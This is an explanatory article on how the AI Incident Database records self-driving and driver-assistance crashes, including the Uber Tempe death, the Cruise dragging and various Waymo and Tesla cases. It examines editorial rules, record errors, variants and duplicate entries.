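# Self-driving and driver-assistance crashes in the AI Incident Database

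## What is the AI Incident Database, and how does a vehicle crash get into it?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public online archive of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Its editors work from published documents, mostly news articles, and give each event a number, a title and a short summary. Self-driving car crashes are among its oldest entries.

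Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started the database because he thought companies were repeating one another's mistakes. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), he argued that AI, unlike aviation, had no collective memory of its failures. He modeled the AIID partly on the US aviation accident database, which combines expert investigations with the basic facts of each flight. McGregor partly credited this practice for the safety of air travel, in which deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. His other model was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, which gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a number that anyone can cite. The AIID adopted the numbering and the searchable text, but it has no crash investigators, so an entry can be no better than what journalists, companies and agencies have published.

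The database opened to the public in November 2020 (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, 2022). It then held more than 1,000 source documents and was a project of the Partnership on AI, a body funded by technology companies and governed jointly by its corporate and non-profit members. The Responsible AI Collaborative, set up for the purpose, now runs it. The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists McGregor as executive director, Daniel Atherton as lead editor, and only those two as incident editors. The Digital Safety Research Institute, part of UL Research Institutes, contributes engineers and other support under a partnership that the Collaborative's board announced in *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (AI Incident Database, 2024). Atherton does much of the collecting. The site's leaderboard credits him with 902 new incidents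 and the next named contributor, Khoa Lam, with 93.

By the end of July 2026, the numbering had reached Incident 1618. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incident numbers since the start of May and classified 18 under physical-world autonomy and robotics. At least nine of those 18 concern self-driving taxis (robotaxis). The database holds slightly fewer incidents than the highest number suggests, because editors retire a number when they find two records of the same event.

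### Reports, incident records and issues

The database's editors keep reports separate from incident records. A report is one source document, which they copy in with its original title, author, date and text. An incident record is a numbered entry that the editors write, and it marks where one event begins and ends. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026; Version 2, 1 October 2026) tells editors never to base that boundary on a headline.

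One record can hold many reports. McGregor's early example was the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where 18 reports under one number recorded differing views on how far technology or people were to blame. If a second newspaper covers a robotaxi crash, or the victim sues a year later, the new document joins the existing record. Some later developments also count as responses, which are concrete actions that someone took because of the incident, such as a company suspending its service, a regulator investigating, or the parties settling. A general policy announcement counts only if its makers tied it to the event or to a defined group of events.

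The AIID classifies material that describes a danger but no harmful event as an "issue". McGregor and colleagues proposed this category in 2022, after a backlog of such submissions built up in the review queue. A paper showing that someone could in theory fool a car's vision system would be an issue until a car on a real road went wrong for that reason. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development uses "hazard" for much the same thing, and the AIID's editors said in 2024 that they would align their term with it, but version 2 of the guide still uses "issue".

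### Near harm and Uber's red lights

An event that injures nobody and damages nothing can still be an incident if it nearly caused harm. Under the guide, a near harm qualifies if the AI system helped create a chain of events that could easily have ended in harm and something outside the system stopped it. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts its power therefore qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because the safeguard was built into the system.

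*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses *Incident 8* as its example. In December 2016, Uber was testing self-driving Volvos in San Francisco when a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of them going through a red light. Uber blamed the person monitoring the car and suspended them. Two months later, Fortune (2017) reported that a New York Times investigation, based on two anonymous employees and internal documents, had traced the violations to the cars' mapping software, which had missed at least six red lights.

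The dispute over the cause affects whether the event belongs in the database. If a person drove the car through the red light, as Uber first said, no AI system played a part. The editors describe the incident in one sentence, about Uber vehicles running red lights during street testing, and don't mention the dispute. They dated it 15 August 2014, more than two years before the events in the reports, without explaining why. The nine reports range from coverage in Wired and the San Francisco Examiner to a magazine list of AI "gone wild" and a Medium post whose headline, about Uber denouncing traffic-light laws, reads as satire.

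The definition of near harm is also unclear for test cars with a human monitor. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include its human operators. When a safety driver brakes just in time, one editor could decide that someone outside the system prevented the harm and create an incident record, while another could decide that the system's own safeguard worked as intended and not create one. The guide has no rule for choosing between these readings.

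### One robotaxi collision, step by step

On 23 January 2026, during morning drop-off at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. No safety operator was in the car. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, reported minor injuries. These details come from *ODI Resume* (2026), the two-page notice with which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation five days after the crash. The AI Incident Database's editors recorded the crash as *Incident 1361*. They created the record months before Version 2 of the guide came out, so comparing the record with the guide also shows what the current rules would change.

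An editor starts with five questions:

1. Is there a specific event?
2. Is an AI system identifiable?
3. Did the system help to cause the event?
4. Was there harm, or credible near harm?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

Most of this is easy to establish in the Santa Monica case. The date and place are known, Waymo's fifth-generation automated driving system was in control, the child was injured, and a federal agency has documented the main facts. The injury need not be serious. Under the guide, even a narrowly avoided collision may qualify, but ordinary friction, such as an annoying product, does not.

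The guide's test for causation is whether this specific harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the system's action, output, omission or delegated authority. The child would not have been hit if the robotaxi had not been on the street, but it is much less certain that an attentive human driving the same car at the same spot would have avoided the collision, since the child came out from behind an SUV. Atherton and McGregor do not specify which of these comparisons an editor should make. This seldom matters for crashes in practice, because their table of examples classes a specific collision involving an automated driving system as an incident by default. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to determine what would have happened without the system, even for people with full access to the technology.

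The editor then chooses a baseline source, the document that first establishes the record. A primary public document, such as a regulator's notice or a court filing, ranks highest if ordinary readers can open and understand it. Independent journalism comes next, then specialised or local reporting with facts available nowhere else, and finally a first-hand social-media post if nothing better exists. Between sources of similar quality, the editor takes the earliest one without a paywall.

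By that ranking, the NHTSA notice should be the baseline. The record instead has two news stories attached, from CNBC and Al Jazeera, and its description is less complete as a result. The editors don't mention the SUV, the crossing guard or the other children nearby. They note that regulators opened an investigation, but not that it covers whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limit, and how it behaved after the impact. The notice is hardly independent, though, because it is based on a report that Waymo had to file under a standing NHTSA order, and the judgement that the injuries were minor is Waymo's.

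Editors date an incident to the day of the harmful event when they can. Otherwise they use the first available of these, in order: the first harm in an ongoing episode, the earliest identifiable event in a series, the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation, the first public report, and the publication date of the baseline source. Incident 1361 is therefore dated 23 January, although NHTSA opened its file on 28 January and Axios published *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) the next day. The same order would have put Incident 8 in December 2016.

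The title is "Waymo Autonomous Vehicle Reportedly Struck Child Near Elementary School in Santa Monica, California". It fits the guide's pattern well, with the past tense, a named company, a concrete harm, and enough geography for a reader who has never heard of the place. The weak point is "Reportedly". Atherton and McGregor want editors to state an event directly when the company admits it and to hedge only what is in dispute, and Waymo itself told NHTSA that its car had struck the child. The description also says that the child "allegedly" suffered minor injuries and that the car was "purportedly" running on Waymo's fifth-generation system, although NHTSA states as fact that the car was using that system. Because the hedges are spread so evenly, a reader cannot tell which claims are in doubt.

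The same vocabulary is useful in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1540* (2026), where accounts of the crash conflict. Six days before the Santa Monica collision, a Zoox robotaxi and the door of a parked Cadillac collided in San Francisco, and a street-outreach worker hurt his hand. The man's manager told Mission Local (2026) that the robotaxi struck the door as the worker was getting out. Zoox said that he had opened the door into its vehicle, according to SFist (2026). The database's editors wrote that the robotaxi "reportedly collided" with the door and included Zoox's account in the description.

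The remaining four fields record who developed the system, who deployed it, who was harmed or nearly harmed, and which systems were involved. Version 2 calls for a specific name and a reusable class, so that a search for all automated driving systems also finds Waymo's. Products belong only in the systems field. Incident 1361 departs from these rules in several places.

| Field | Entry in Incident 1361 | Entry under Version 2 |
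|---|---|---|
| Developer | Waymo, plus five systems | Waymo; automated driving system developers |
| Deployer | Waymo, plus the same five systems | Waymo; automated driving system deployers |
| Harmed party | An unnamed elementary school student, pedestrians, minors, students, educational communities, the general public | Child pedestrians, or the nearest existing class; no name |
| Implicated systems | Fifth-generation Waymo Driver, pedestrian detection, perception, braking and decision-making systems | Fifth-generation Waymo Driver; automated driving systems |

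The surplus tags can mislead readers. An entry for the braking system or the pedestrian detection system suggests that this component failed, but NHTSA had not found any such failure when it opened its investigation.

### The guide's rules for vehicles

Atherton and McGregor's guide has a short section on cars, which begins by distinguishing two technologies that news stories often confuse. An automated driving system performs the driving task itself, as in a robotaxi. A driver-assistance system steers or brakes while the human driver remains responsible for supervising it. Editors should choose the tag that fits the technology, even if the brand name implies more autonomy. Editors applied this rule to a fatal crash into a Texas home, which they titled "Tesla Driver Reportedly Said Driver-Assistance Mode Was Engaged". The title classifies the technology as driver assistance and attributes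 the claim that it was engaged to the driver.

The choice of class can also affect who appears as the deployer. The guide's definition covers anyone who operated or intentionally used the system, which is normally the company for a robotaxi but may be the driver for a driver-assistance system.

A vehicle can get into the database without hitting anything. Traffic obstruction, unsafe manoeuvres and interference with emergency services ordinarily count, as do collisions and property damage. The AI Incident Roundup for May to July 2026 includes a Waymo car that reportedly obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, another that reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, and a Zoox car that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic.

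A recall is usually a response to a crash, so it doesn't get its own incident number. For example, SFist reported that Zoox recalled a few hundred vehicles after a crash in Las Vegas, and that recall belonged with the record of the crash. But if a recall notice discloses crashes that nobody had documented before, editors can use it as evidence for new records. Editors decide separately whether a series of similar crashes needs one record or several, based on the database's concept of a variant.

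### Why "implicated" does not mean "at fault"

To be implicated, a system must have played an important role in the chain of events, but it need not be the main cause. Under the guide, editors should not take the word to mean that something illegal happened or that the system had a technical defect. *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a Las Vegas crash that illustrates the difference. Shortly after noon on 8 November 2017, a truck collided at low speed with a self-driving shuttle carrying seven passengers and an attendant. The NTSB investigates accidents in the United States but has no power to regulate.

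The truck was backing into an alley. According to the news story *Feds: Truck driver likely caused self-driving shuttle crash* (2019), the shuttle's sensors detected the truck and slowed the shuttle, the attendant stopped it, and the truck kept coming. Nobody was hurt, and the police ticketed the truck driver. The NTSB said the probable cause was the driver's backing manoeuvre and "his expectation that the shuttle would stop at a sufficient distance from his vehicle". Land Line's *Safety board blames trucker, self-driving shuttle attendant for crash* reports that the NTSB found the attendant had also played a part.

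The shuttle still passes the but-for test, because the two vehicles would probably never have touched if it had stopped as far back as the truck driver expected. The crash therefore warrants a record, but its entry in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 23*, gives readers little help in judging the shuttle's part. The description names the companies and mentions the delivery truck and that it was the shuttle's first day of service, but omits which vehicle backed into the other and what the NTSB concluded.

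The site's software also turns the tags on each record into a standard sentence, in which the companies "developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed" the listed parties. This wording describes every crash as the AI system's fault, no matter whom investigators blamed. The only qualification is the word "Alleged" at the start of the sentence.

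## What do the records of the Uber, Cruise and Waymo events contain, and what do they leave out?

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. CNET called it the first known death from an autonomous vehicle accident on a public road. The AI Incident Database's *Uber AV Killed Pedestrian in Arizona* (Incident 4) has 25 reports attached, but its description is a single sentence. The editors wrote that an Uber vehicle in autonomous mode struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, but did not explain how or why.

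### The Tempe crash

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives a much fuller account. The car was a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had modified to run a driving system it was still developing. At 9:58 pm the car was on the second lap of a test route and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at 45 mph.

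The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. A car at 45 mph covers about 370 feet in that time, far more than it needs to stop. The system tracked her until the crash, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking system was specified to handle. Uber had also decided not to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and relied on the operator to step in.

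The operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Two further factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

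The NTSB named one person's inattention as the probable cause, but it addressed every recommendation to an institution. It recommended that NHTSA make companies submit a safety self-assessment before testing on public roads, that Arizona require companies to explain in an application how they would deal with inattentive operators, and that Uber finish setting up a safety management system.

### How the explanation changed over 25 reports

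The earliest article in the record contains an error. Quartz, citing the New York Times, reported the day after the crash that the car had hit a woman "at a crosswalk". This makes it look much more likely that she had the right of way. The editors' description omits where she was crossing, so a reader who stops at the first report will think she was at a crosswalk.

Within the first weeks, the Guardian quoted experts who, after seeing video of the crash, called it a "catastrophic failure" of the technology. Ars Technica and CNET then repeated a report from The Information, based on two anonymous sources, that a software problem was to blame. CNET explained that this software decided how the car should react to objects it had already detected. After the NTSB published preliminary findings, CityLab wrote about a "handoff problem" between the car and the person supervising it, and Forbes focused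 on the missing emergency stop.

The account of the crash changed again when the Tempe police released a 318-page report. The police had evidence that the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming *The Voice* on her phone, and they called the crash "entirely avoidable". Seven of the database's 25 reports on the crash mention the streaming in their headline or opening lines. Only one, from The Register in 2019, covers the NTSB's later evidence, including that Uber had not designed the system to detect jaywalking pedestrians. *'I'm the Operator'*, Wired's 2022 profile of Vasquez, is the last report.

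These explanations are mostly compatible, and the NTSB's findings include a version of nearly all of them. But someone who reads a few of the reports at random will probably learn about the television show and may well miss the braking design. The NTSB's report isn't attached, and 22 of the 25 articles date from 2018, the year before the investigation ended. Two more sentences in the description, on the operator and on Uber's safety practices, could have made up for this.

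The record is also out of date on the legal outcome. It includes a CNET story about Uber's settlement with Herzberg's family and an ABC15 story about possible charges against the operator, Vasquez. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The newest report in the record was published a year before her plea.

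### The Cruise dragging

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence from two documents commissioned by Cruise, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis of the causes. The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver had been waiting side by side at a red light. After it turned green, the pedestrian began crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She got across the robotaxi's lane, but oncoming traffic stopped her in front of the Nissan.

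| Seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph; its driver later flees |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath |
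| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The robotaxi started moving again because its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions, to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". The car might have travelled up to 100 feet, but it stopped when it detected that a wheel was slipping. Remote staff had connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already moving.

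Cruise's defence was that none of this would have happened without the hit-and-run driver. Koopman accepts that as narrowly true but thinks it leaves out too much. The robotaxi had sped up the whole time the pedestrian was crossing its lane, and it did not react when the Nissan hit her a few feet away. The technical analysis found that the robotaxi would have avoided contact if it had braked as soon as she came back into its lane. It also acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

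### What Cruise told the authorities

By the time Cruise met officials the next day, more than 100 of its people knew about the dragging. According to Koopman, the company showed San Francisco officials the full video and discussed the dragging with them. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging and that it had found out from another agency. Quinn Emanuel attributed this partly to a poor internet connection while the video played and partly to Cruise's failure to raise the subject. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers did not interview anyone at the DMV.

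NHTSA reportedly received the full video, but Cruise did not show all of it or discuss the dragging at their meeting. Reporters saw a version that ended at impact. Cruise said it had disclosed the full video to state and federal officials, according to *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software* (Krisher, 2023).

The written evidence is harder to explain away than what happened in the meetings. Cruise had to send NHTSA one report within a day of the crash and another within ten days, and both left out the dragging. A paralegal drafted them with little oversight, but internal messages show that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had approved a draft narrative that omitted the dragging. Koopman advises readers to assume that even the commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

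The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update that would keep them stationary after a similar crash. Krisher reported Cruise's statement that, without the update, such a crash with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

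The AI Incident Database's editors recorded the crash as Incident 726, *A Self-Driving Cruise Robot Taxi Reportedly Struck and Dragged a Pedestrian*. Their description begins with Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian, for between $8 million and $12 million. They then explain that a human-driven car hit her first, that the robotaxi dragged her 20 feet, and that Cruise suspended operations. They leave out that the robotaxi stopped between the second impact and the drag. This is the most important detail for anyone studying the software, because it means the software made a separate decision to move the car. They also leave out the recall and the dispute over disclosure.

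The record probably emphasizes the 2024 settlement because three of its four reports, from Fortune, the Washington Post and the San Francisco Standard, are about it. The fourth is a Reuters story from the day after the crash, when officials were still gathering details. The record's number, 726, falls between those of events from February and August 2024, so the editors seem to have created the entry when the settlement was in the news. They correctly tagged the three later articles as responses but still began the description with the response. None of the four headlines is about the permits, the recall or what Cruise told regulators, and neither Koopman's paper nor the Quinn Emanuel report is attached.

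### Waymo's collisions

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. Its oldest collision record has more reports than the record of the Tempe death, and covers a crash on 14 February 2016, when a Google test car pulled out in front of a public bus in Mountain View, California. The BBC's *Google self-driving car hits a bus* (2016) reports that the car was doing 2 mph and the bus 15 mph, and that nobody was hurt. The test driver had seen the bus coming and expected it to slow down. Google accepted some responsibility and adjusted its software.

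The AI Incident Database's *Google Waymo Vehicle and Bus Allegedly Collide in California* (Incident 71) once had as its title a newspaper headline about Google admitting its car "got it wrong". The new title is more neutral about blame, but "Allegedly" casts doubt on the collision itself, which Google had reported to the DMV and which was caught on video.

Small wording errors in two of the later collision records affect what a reader would conclude about the technology. One is in the AI Incident Database's *Waymo Software Flaw Reportedly Leads to Double Collision with Tow Truck* (Incident 640), about two Waymo cars that hit the same vehicle in Phoenix, minutes apart, in December 2023. The editors wrote that the cars hit a tow truck and listed its unnamed owner as the harmed party. According to a headline from The Autopian in the same record, they hit a pickup that was being towed backwards.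 The pickup's odd orientation confused the software, so the mistake leaves out the most useful fact about the crash. Waymo's post about the resulting software recall is one of the record's three reports.

The AI Incident Database's *A Self-Driving Waymo Robotaxi Reportedly Collided with a Bicyclist* (Incident 647) covers a San Francisco crash in February 2024 that caused minor injuries. The editors wrote that the car reportedly "failed to detect" a cyclist who was behind a truck. They left out Waymo's account, which Gizmodo published, that the cyclist followed the truck closely and turned left into the car's path, and that the car braked hard once the cyclist was fully visible. Waymo had an interest in this version, but the editors should have included it because a blocked view is a different problem from failing to detect a visible cyclist. They also wrote that the crash reportedly showed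 a vulnerability in how autonomous vehicles cope with complex streets, but one collision with a hidden cyclist is weak evidence for that.

### Harassment, honking and a cat

Other Waymo records involve no collision between vehicles, and sometimes no physical harm. *Reported Glitch in Waymo Self-Driving Cars Purportedly Triggers Regular All-Night Honking* (Incident 794) describes cars that kept San Francisco residents awake in August 2024 by honking at one another in a parking lot. Waymo acknowledged the problem after several weeks and began working on a fix.

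The AI Incident Database's *Waymo* page also lists Incident 854, in which two men stood in front of a robotaxi in September 2024 and demanded a passenger's contact details. The car stayed still, as a robotaxi should when people are in its way, and the passenger felt trapped. The men caused the danger, but a human driver might have found a way out, which is presumably why the editors treat the car as implicated. In Incident 1269, a robotaxi ran over Kit Kat, a well-known neighbourhood cat, in October 2025. Waymo said the cat had darted under the car as the car pulled away. The editors included Waymo's account and mentioned that residents had tried to intervene.

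### The most serious records added in 2026

Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit a child in Santa Monica in January, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. KQED also found in federal records that this was the second time a Waymo had made contact with a child. The AI Incident Database's description includes neither detail. The braking speeds would help a reader judge the car's performance, although they come from the company.

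Some other 2026 events injured nobody but could have been much worse. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page describes 13 robotaxis that entered closed or active freeway construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco between 11 April and 18 May, allegedly at freeway speeds (Incident 1547). *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that some had driven past ramp closures. Waymo recalled all 3,871 driving systems with the flaw, though only 13 cars are known to have entered a construction zone.

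In April an empty robotaxi in San Antonio drove into floodwater, which swept it into a waterway (Incident 1544). Waymo told regulators that the car had detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed, and kept driving. A separate recall covered 3,791 systems. In November, several robotaxis stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco, and human drivers steered into deeper water to get around one of them (Incident 1835).

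The editors describe these events considerably better than they describe the Tempe crash. They explain what the cars did, attribute claims to whoever made them, and include the response. For the November floods, they say that the cause remains unclear. For the ambulance that a Waymo blocked in Austin, they note that the ambulance service found no significant effect on patient care.

A death in Dallas on 7 August 2026 could be difficult to describe in an incident record. Police said a car hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). But in the title of its accompanying video, CBS described the Waymo as striking the man. As with Cruise, an editor would need to find out what the robotaxi did after the first impact before deciding whether it had played an important part.

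### What the report count measures

The database's lists show the number of reports next to each record's title. That number has little to do with how badly anyone was hurt, though a reader could easily take it for a sign of importance.

| Event | Harm | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Google car and bus, 2016 | No injuries | 27 |
| Uber, Tempe, 2018 | One death | 25 |
| Waymo passenger and harassers, 2024 | Passenger felt trapped | 8 |
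| Waymo and cat, 2025 | Cat killed | 7 |
| Cruise dragging, 2023 | Pedestrian critically injured | 4 |
| Waymo and cyclist, 2024 | Minor injuries | 4 |
| Waymo and child, 2026 | Minor injuries | 2 |
| Waymo honking, 2024 | Lost sleep | 2 |

The count is the number of documents that editors have attached so far. It is inflated for the bus collision, since only 16 of the 27 reports in the AI Incident Database's record are about that crash, judging by their headlines and opening lines. Eight cover a crash in September 2016 in which a van ran a red light and hit a Google car. The other three cover a 2018 crash in Arizona, an Apple test car, and whether Google's project could survive a fatal accident. Three of the 16 bus stories, from CBS News, HuffPost Canada and the Guardian, open with the same sentence about the car learning "the hard way not to tussle with a public bus", so they are probably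 copies of one agency story.

Novelty accounts for some of the remaining difference in the number of reports. The bus collision was the first that Google's software had helped to cause, and reporters who had been waiting for one wrote about it at length. The number also depends on when someone checks. The AI Incident Database's *Autonomous vehicle systems* page showed two reports about the cat in June 2026 and seven by September. The cat had died the previous October, so the increase reflects editors adding reports late.

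Editors may also differ in how many articles they collect. McGregor edited the bus record, and he and Khoa Lam edited the Tempe one. Atherton edited the records of the Cruise dragging, the towed pickup, the cyclist, the honking and the Santa Monica child, none of which has more than four reports. After the Cruise dragging, a permit was suspended, vehicles were recalled and a chief executive left. All of this made the news, so the record's four reports can't be a fair measure of press attention either.

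## When do many similar crashes share one record?

Carmakers install the same driving software in thousands of cars, so one flaw can cause hundreds of similar crashes. Editors who give each crash its own record have to find sources, write a description and choose tags every time. Combining the crashes in one record saves that work, but readers can no longer cite or count them individually. Paeth and colleagues call this problem "multiplicity" and use autonomous vehicles as one example.

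### Variants and their numbers

In 2022, when the database had just over 300 incidents, McGregor and colleagues proposed a way to record many similar incidents. They imagined that a facial recognition system kept misidentifying people at a checkpoint and that someone reported every error. Editors would soon fall behind, because people must also investigate and classify each new record. McGregor and colleagues suggested writing a full record for the first error and listing the rest under it as "variants". They defined a variant as an incident that has the same causative factors, similar harms and the same intelligent systems as a known incident.

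The proposal included a longer identifier for citing a single variant, in the form NAMESPACE:INCIDENT#.VARIANT#. The namespace is the organisation that assigned the number, so AIID:52.3 would be variant 3 of Incident 52 in the AI Incident Database. A plain number would still mean the original incident, so old citations would keep working. McGregor and colleagues expected some countries to set up their own databases, and the namespace would prevent confusion if two databases used the same number for different incidents.

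In the AI Incident Database, a variant, unlike other incidents, needs no report from outside the database. This rule appears in the site's standard note on variants, which is included in *Incident 1300*, a record about Waymo cars and school buses. The rule makes variants quick to add, but it also allows a crash to be added based only on one person's account.

### The 2026 decision sequence

Atherton and McGregor kept the variant in Version 2 of the guide but loosened the definition slightly, so that the causes need only be "substantially similar". An editor with a new source works through these steps:

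1. Search for an existing record.
2. If the source is about the same event, attach it to that record.
3. If it describes a distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm, consider a variant.
4. If the event differs meaningfully in its actors, system, mechanism, setting or harm, create a new incident and, where useful, link it to the old one as a related incident.
5. If there is no qualifying event, classify the material as an issue or leave it out.

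The guide's example for step 2 is a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later investigates the obstruction, the regulator's notice belongs in the existing record. If another robotaxi from the same company blocks a different ambulance a month later, the editor must go on to step 3.

Linking two incidents as related is a weaker claim than calling one a variant of the other. Two events can be related because they share a company, a lawsuit or a recall, so editors should not treat the link as proof of a common cause. Atherton and McGregor recommend a related-incident link over a variant when the system involved in one of the events is unknown, or when the mechanisms differ substantially.

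Editors may also create a new incident for an event that passes the variant test if grouping would obscure distinct actors, locations, institutional responses or historical significance. They should explain the choice in a note. Almost every serious crash has its own location, victims and police investigation, so this exception could cover nearly all of them, and the guide largely leaves the decision to the editor.

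Another rule lets editors create one record for a whole series and a second for a single event within it, if both are useful and the editors link them. Atherton and McGregor wrote the rule mainly for coordinated campaigns, such as disinformation operations, but it would also suit a series of crashes in which one led to a major trial.

### Tesla's crashes, singly and in a collection

Two Tesla driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and the newer Full Self-Driving, appear throughout the database. The driver must supervise both, despite the name Full Self-Driving.

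Editors have given most Tesla crashes their own records. The AI Incident Database's *Tesla drivers* page lists separate entries for crashes in Taiwan, Japan, China and Greece, and for two crashes on Interstate 80 in California in October 2026. In Fairfield on 13 October, a Tesla hit an occupied patrol car after entering lanes that police had closed with flares and cones, and the driver reportedly said he had been asleep (Incident 1787). In Vallejo on 22 October, a Tesla hit a 71-year-old pedestrian, who died (Incident 1786). Both drivers reportedly told police that Full Self-Driving was on.

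Incident 20, "A Collection of Tesla Autopilot-Involved Crashes", is the main exception. It contains 22 reports. Judging by their opening lines, ten are about Walter Huang, who died in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. One is about Joshua Brown, who died in Florida in May 2016 in the first known fatal crash with Autopilot on. Three appear to cover crashes into police cars.

The other eight reports are not about Autopilot crashes. Two cover Uber's crash in Tempe. One covers a crash in Fort Lauderdale that killed two teenagers. According to its opening lines, investigators did not expect Autopilot to be involved. Five are general articles, mostly about safety statistics, including one that begins with an imaginary crash in 2025.

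The collection doesn't meet the test for variants either, because Brown's car failed to detect a truck crossing its path, while Huang's steered into a barrier. The police-car crashes would be better candidates, but editors have handled similar crashes inconsistently. The crashes of a Tesla into a parked fire truck in California (Incident 320) and another into a parked police car in Michigan (Incident 333) each have their own record, as does the Fairfield crash.

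### One death in several records

Brown and Huang also have records of their own. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 321* is about Huang's death and has 14 reports. Jeremy Banner, whose Tesla hit a tractor-trailer in Florida on 1 March 2019, has two records, *Incident 353* and Incident 230, which appears on the database's *Tesla users* page.

| Person who died | Main record | Also in |
|---|---|---|
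| Joshua Brown, 2016 | 52 (29 reports) | 20 (1 report) |
| Walter Huang, 2018 | 321 (14 reports) | 20 (10 reports) |
| Elaine Herzberg, 2018 (Uber) | 4 (25 reports) | 20 (2 reports) |
| Jeremy Banner, 2019 | 353 (4 reports) | 230 (1 report) |
| Naibel Benavides Leon, 2019 | 1686 (9 reports) | – |

Listing every death in these records would produce nine entries for these five people. The total could be higher because the AI Incident Database's *Incident 711* covers at least 13 fatal Autopilot crashes without naming them in its description, and some of the Tesla deaths in the table may be among them.

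Matching records by date would not remove the duplicates. Brown died on 7 May 2016, but the database's lists date the collection to June 2016 and his own record to July. Relying on the database's harm labels could also undercount deaths. The labels come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and those for Brown's record list zero lives lost. According to the record's title, Brown was watching a film. The truck driver said so, but a witness who reached the car soon after the crash told federal investigators that he had not seen or heard a video playing.

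### Which Tesla records would fail today's rules?

Several Tesla records are not about a single crash. Here is how an editor would probably treat them, and the duplicate record of Banner's death, under Version 2 of the guide.

| Record | Subject | Probable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Five Autopilot crashes and eight other articles | Split into individual crashes |
| 208 | A surge in complaints about sudden braking | Issue, unless particular events can be identified |
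| 230 | Banner's death | Merge with 353 |
| 478 | A Full Self-Driving recall | Issue, or response to known crashes |
| 711 | An NHTSA investigation | Response to known crashes |
| 889 | At least 16 parking-lot collisions | One record could stand, with an earlier date if known |

The AI Incident Database's editors wrote in the description of *Incident 478* that regulators thought Full Self-Driving increased the risk of a crash, for example by exceeding speed limits or crossing intersections unlawfully. They did not mention any actual crash. Fortune (2023) reported in February that Tesla had recalled 362,758 vehicles to update the software. The record is dated 9 September 2016, so a researcher who plotted Tesla incidents by year would put a 2023 recall in 2016.

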